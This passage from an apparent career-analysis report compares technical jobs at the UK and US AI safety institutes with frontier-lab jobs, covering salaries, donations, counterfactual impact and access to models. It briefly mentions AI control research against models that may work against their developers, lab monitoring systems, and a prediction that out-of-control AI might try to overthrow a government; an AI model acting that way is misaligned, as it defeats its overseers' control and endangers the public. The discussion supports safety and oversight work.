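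The proposal estimates that new PhDs at AI companies often get total compensation of twice the usual federal cap (about $394,000 at the 2026 cap), and senior researchers five times or more (about $986,000 or more). Even a small version of the center, with dozens of staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times CAISI's appropriation. Recent centers of this type took about 18 months to set up, and there is no sign that Commerce has started on one.

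Other proposals would give CAISI a firmer legal basis. The America First Policy Institute notes that no statute authorizes the center, which leaves an administration fairly free to reshape it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, according to Hansen. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not by itself raise salaries or exempt anyone from the trial period.

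Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a broader AI bill in 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the bill but doubted its chances. As of early December 2026, CAISI still appears to have no statute of its own. Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and would have to be reintroduced.

CAISI could raise some salaries without waiting for Congress. If OPM approved critical position pay of $253,100 for five researchers now at the cap, the raises would cost about $280,000 a year in total, less than 3% of the center's appropriation. The higher salary would not match a lab's offer, but it might keep a few senior people who already want to stay.

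## Does the impact of a government role justify the lost pay?

80,000 Hours, a UK charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers, recommends technical government work on AI to people who are suited to it. It is more cautious about working at frontier labs, although it thinks some safety jobs there are among the most valuable available. Whether a particular pay cut is worth taking depends on what the person would achieve in each job and what they would do with the extra money from a lab job.

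### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*, an undated list of more than 20 careers, marks six as key bottlenecks. One is technical governance, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities and advising officials on technical questions. The list also includes AI policy in the US government, technical safety research, and earning to give (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), but doesn't mark them as key bottlenecks. This doesn't rank AISI jobs above lab jobs, because technical governance also includes jobs at nonprofits and labs.

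80,000 Hours' full review of that career, *Technical governance*, is also undated but cites a congressional vote from January 2026. It warns that pay is "significantly lower" than the same skills would earn in industry, that the gap widens with seniority, and that the jobs are less secure. But it also says that candidates, though they need a quantitative background, don't have to be at the research frontier, and that being able to explain technical ideas to officials often matters more.

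80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, apparently written before the November 2026 midterms, recommends that path too. But it advises against starting in a low-level civil-service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people with a lot of relevant experience outside government, which would include many lab researchers. It also warns that government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most governance careers, for example by giving the impression that someone is managing the risks when nobody is. A testing institute could give that impression by passing a dangerous model.

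80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially updated in August 2024) concludes that "it's complicated". It favours lab jobs in safety, security and some kinds of governance, and recommends avoiding most others unless the applicant greatly trusts the company's leadership. It lists AISI and CAISI among the top alternatives, but says they are at a disadvantage in recruiting because they pay less. It also discloses that a cofounder of the charity's largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

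80,000 Hours has since taken a more urgent tone. Its *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises November lectures by Paul Christiano, who has left his post as CAISI's head of AI safety. Christiano thinks out-of-control AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. Earlier that autumn, the charity's podcast host, Rob Wiblin, asked everyone at AI companies to reconsider whether their current role is their best opportunity for impact, and to move if it isn't. He thinks helping to advance AI capabilities looks worse than it used to, and that there are new opportunities outside the companies.

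### What a government can do that a lab cannot

Geoffrey Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before starting at AISI in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he gives two main reasons for the move: safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and market pressure pushed labs to put speed before caution. He thought a government could bring the risks into the open and help companies coordinate on safer choices. He also thought that technical work close to policy had an even greater shortage of people, especially senior ones, than safety research in labs.

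Irving also had a personal reason. Safety work in a lab can also speed up AI progress, and he found the arguments for accepting that "uneasy to live in day to day".

The main objection is that labs have better access to the technology. 80,000 Hours points out that a safety researcher at a lab may have stronger models, more computing power and more information than anyone outside. The researcher may also be able to fix a problem directly, while an AISI tester has to report it and wait. One lab's safety practices can also spread to others. Anthropic's 2023 policy of tying safety measures to a model's abilities seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar policies.

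When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety research he would have wanted to do was better suited to a lab. Irving (2026), in *Reflections on AISI*, calls that "a bad take". He still thinks labs are the easiest place for work that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) or full access to the inner workings of the most capable models. But he thinks lab teams come to see that work as the important part of safety research, and so explore a fairly narrow range of strategies.

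AISI's work on AI control is an example of what outsiders can do. Control researchers look for ways to limit the damage from a model that may be working against its developers. When AISI began, no developer had such defences, so its researchers simulated some and attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitoring systems of this kind, although Irving doesn't claim that AISI caused this.

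Irving's account is well informed but not impartial, since he was still recruiting for AISI when he wrote it. He says some of AISI's work is good because it happens inside government and some because AISI is an independent research organisation. His account is therefore partly an argument for independence, which a nonprofit can also offer. He was leaving AISI, for family reasons, to start a nonprofit.

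Researchers can get access even to a lab's secrets without a government job. According to 80,000 Hours, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 with data that almost nobody outside the company had seen. AISI's access to ministers would be the hardest thing for a nonprofit to match, so a researcher whose project doesn't need that access has less reason to choose the government.

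### Whether the work changes decisions

AISI cannot give companies orders, so its influence depends on persuading those who can. 80,000 Hours argues in its November 2025 guide, *The US AI policy landscape*, that such informal power can matter as much as legal authority.

There is some evidence that the impact justifies the lost pay. In his first days at AISI, Irving helped with the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024. He says that AISI's results on Anthropic's Mythos model got wide attention in the British government and others. OpenAI and Anthropic have also credited the institutes. In September 2025, each described fixes it had made after AISI and CAISI found weaknesses in its systems. OpenAI said it took no more than one business day to fix two flaws that CAISI found in its ChatGPT agent.

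Irving adds that much of AISI's influence is behind the scenes. That is plausible for an institute that advises ministers, but outsiders can't check it.

In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to AISI for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). Anthropic had released the model only to a set of American organisations. The decision may not have been entirely Anthropic's. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's earlier access as "a system of patronage" that depended on the companies and, officials suspected, on the US government.

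The British government regained the access within weeks. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But Narayan declined to promise that the arrangement would last, because Britain relies on other countries' technology.

The episode weakens the case for joining AISI but doesn't defeat it. Ministers cared enough about the testing to lobby Washington for it. Still, a researcher who joins AISI to test the most capable models could lose access to them because of a decision in another country, while a former colleague at the lab keeps working with them.

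CAISI is closer to the government with power over the labs, but losing staff and directors has weakened it. A White House cyber office, not CAISI, made the request to hold back models from Britain. Ruberry reports growing concern about the lack of transparency around the Trump administration's AI security framework. If CAISI's findings go mainly to the White House, its researchers may struggle to tell whether their work made a difference.

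The best argument for joining CAISI now is that it could become much more important. Wiblin calls it the likely home of US AI regulation and wants Congress to expand it through must-pass funding bills, according to 80,000 Hours. He estimates that Britain spends about 50 times as much relative to the size of its economy. Openings for new policy are hard to predict, and *The US AI policy landscape* warns that people who wait for one before moving may be too late. The risk of joining early is that an expansion might not come before the researcher's appointment ends.

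### Whether someone else would have done it as well

A researcher's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if they take the job and what would happen if they didn't. If AISI would otherwise have hired someone almost as good, the researcher adds only the difference between their work and that person's, even if the work is important.

Suppose a strong researcher does 100 units of useful work a year on a 24-month contract, and the runner-up would have done 80. Of the 200 units the strong researcher does, only 40 are added by hiring them over the runner-up. If AISI would have needed six months to find the runner-up, that person would have done only 120 units in the remaining 18 months, so the strong researcher adds 80. As this invented example shows, a long vacancy can matter as much as a difference in ability. A full estimate would also count what the runner-up does instead,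 which may be useful safety work elsewhere.

The lab, too, will hire someone else. If it can easily replace a departing safety researcher, as its high pay should help it do, little lab work will be lost. But 80,000 Hours says that safety jobs at labs can be very hard to fill, and takes the high salaries as a sign that labs are short of talent.

The charity is sceptical of relying on replaceability at all, including to argue that taking a harmful lab job makes no difference because someone else would do it anyway. It replies that a job offer is evidence that the candidate would do the work better than the next person, and that the effect of being replaceable is usually too hard to model to matter much in the decision. The same reasoning supports taking a useful government job.

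The evidence that candidates are scarce is mixed. NIST cited a shortage when it sped up CAISI's hiring, and 80,000 Hours says technical governance has far more open jobs than qualified people. But both institutes have had periods with few or no technical openings. When the budget limits the number of posts, another good applicant mostly displaces someone else.

Senior people look harder to replace than junior researchers, so they have a stronger claim to make a difference in a government role. In 2026 Irving was openly asking experienced research directors to come and do his job. But senior people also tend to give up more money.

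### What the lost pay could do as donations

A lab researcher can give some of the extra salary away. For the government job to do more good, it has to beat the lab job and the donations together:

good done in government > good done at the lab + good done by the donations

The largest gap between the London salaries is £485,000 a year before tax. Donating 10% of that would come to £48,500 a year, and donating half to £242,500. The table shows the same calculation for Anthropic's alignment job. These figures are illustrative and leave out equity.

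| Anthropic salary | Gap with £145,000 | 10% donated | 50% donated |
|---|---|---|---|
| £630,000 (scaling, maximum) | £485,000 | £48,500 | £242,500 |
| £370,000 (alignment, maximum) | £225,000 | £22,500 | £112,500 |
| £260,000 (alignment, minimum) | £115,000 | £11,500 | £57,500 |

The £630,000 job produces the largest donations, but 80,000 Hours worries most about this kind of work because it thinks scaling up models probably does more than other work to speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe. For anyone who agrees, the work itself is a harm that the donations have to outweigh. The alignment salaries are a fairer comparison for most people considering AISI.

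Someone who took the lab job and donated half of the £485,000 pay gap would still take home about £124,000 a year more than at AISI. In England, income tax and National Insurance take 47% of earnings at this level, so the extra £485,000 is worth about £257,000 in take-home pay. Tax relief would cut the cost of the £242,500 donation to about £133,000.

A nonprofit with AISI's pay scale could use £242,500 to pay one person £145,000 and another £95,000, before employer costs. A researcher who would really donate that much has to ask whether their own move to government would achieve more than those two people. Someone who would donate 10% of the pay gap between the alignment job and the government one could fund only a fifth to a third of AISI's lowest technical salary.

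Donations help less if there is nobody to hire. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance grantmaking at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, thinks many of the organisations the field needs could attract substantial funding but lack people willing to build them, according to 80,000 Hours. Muehlhauser is well placed to know, though Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so the two may share assumptions. If this view is right, a capable person who moves into government usually does more good than the donations in the table would. The comparison is closer for someone with lab shares worth millions, who could fund a whole team.

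People may also donate less than they intend to, so a fair comparison uses the share of income they are likely to give. High pay and stock that vests over time lead some lab employees to stay longer than they think they should, a problem known as "golden handcuffs".

### How temporary the loss is

A government job can lead to a job at a lab. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. But she came from economic policy in the Biden White House, so her move doesn't show that a research engineer could return to a lab at the same level. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, is a closer match and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. But he was already well known for helping to invent a standard way of training models from human feedback, so he isn't typical either.

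Career capital means the skills, contacts and reputation that help in later jobs. 80,000 Hours considers labs among the best places to gain it in AI, and says government institutes are often good for it too. A tester at AISI learns how officials make decisions and how models from several companies behave, but falls behind on how labs train their best models. That could make it harder to go back to a job in training than to one in evaluation or policy.

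A researcher who returns to a frontier lab stops losing pay but doesn't recover what they gave up. Two years at £145,000 a year instead of Anthropic's London alignment salary costs them between £230,000 and £450,000 before tax. They also miss two years of equity, and any new grant will be priced at the company's value when they return.

The prospect of returning also creates a conflict of interest. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to go easy on its models, but also a reason to find serious flaws, since that would show the company how good they are. Selling lab shares doesn't remove this conflict, and restrictions on contact after leaving come too late to affect the testing. Governments could ban testers from joining the labs for several years, but that would prolong the pay cut and probably drive away many of the people they need.

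How much this matters depends on how soon the important decisions will come. If Christiano is right about the danger in 2027, a two-year contract starting now covers the critical period, and a researcher should care much more about what they can do in the job than how it helps their later career. *The US AI policy landscape* similarly suggests moving into AI-focused work sooner if the key decisions are three to five years away. Someone who expects slower progress has more reason to build skills at a lab before joining the government.
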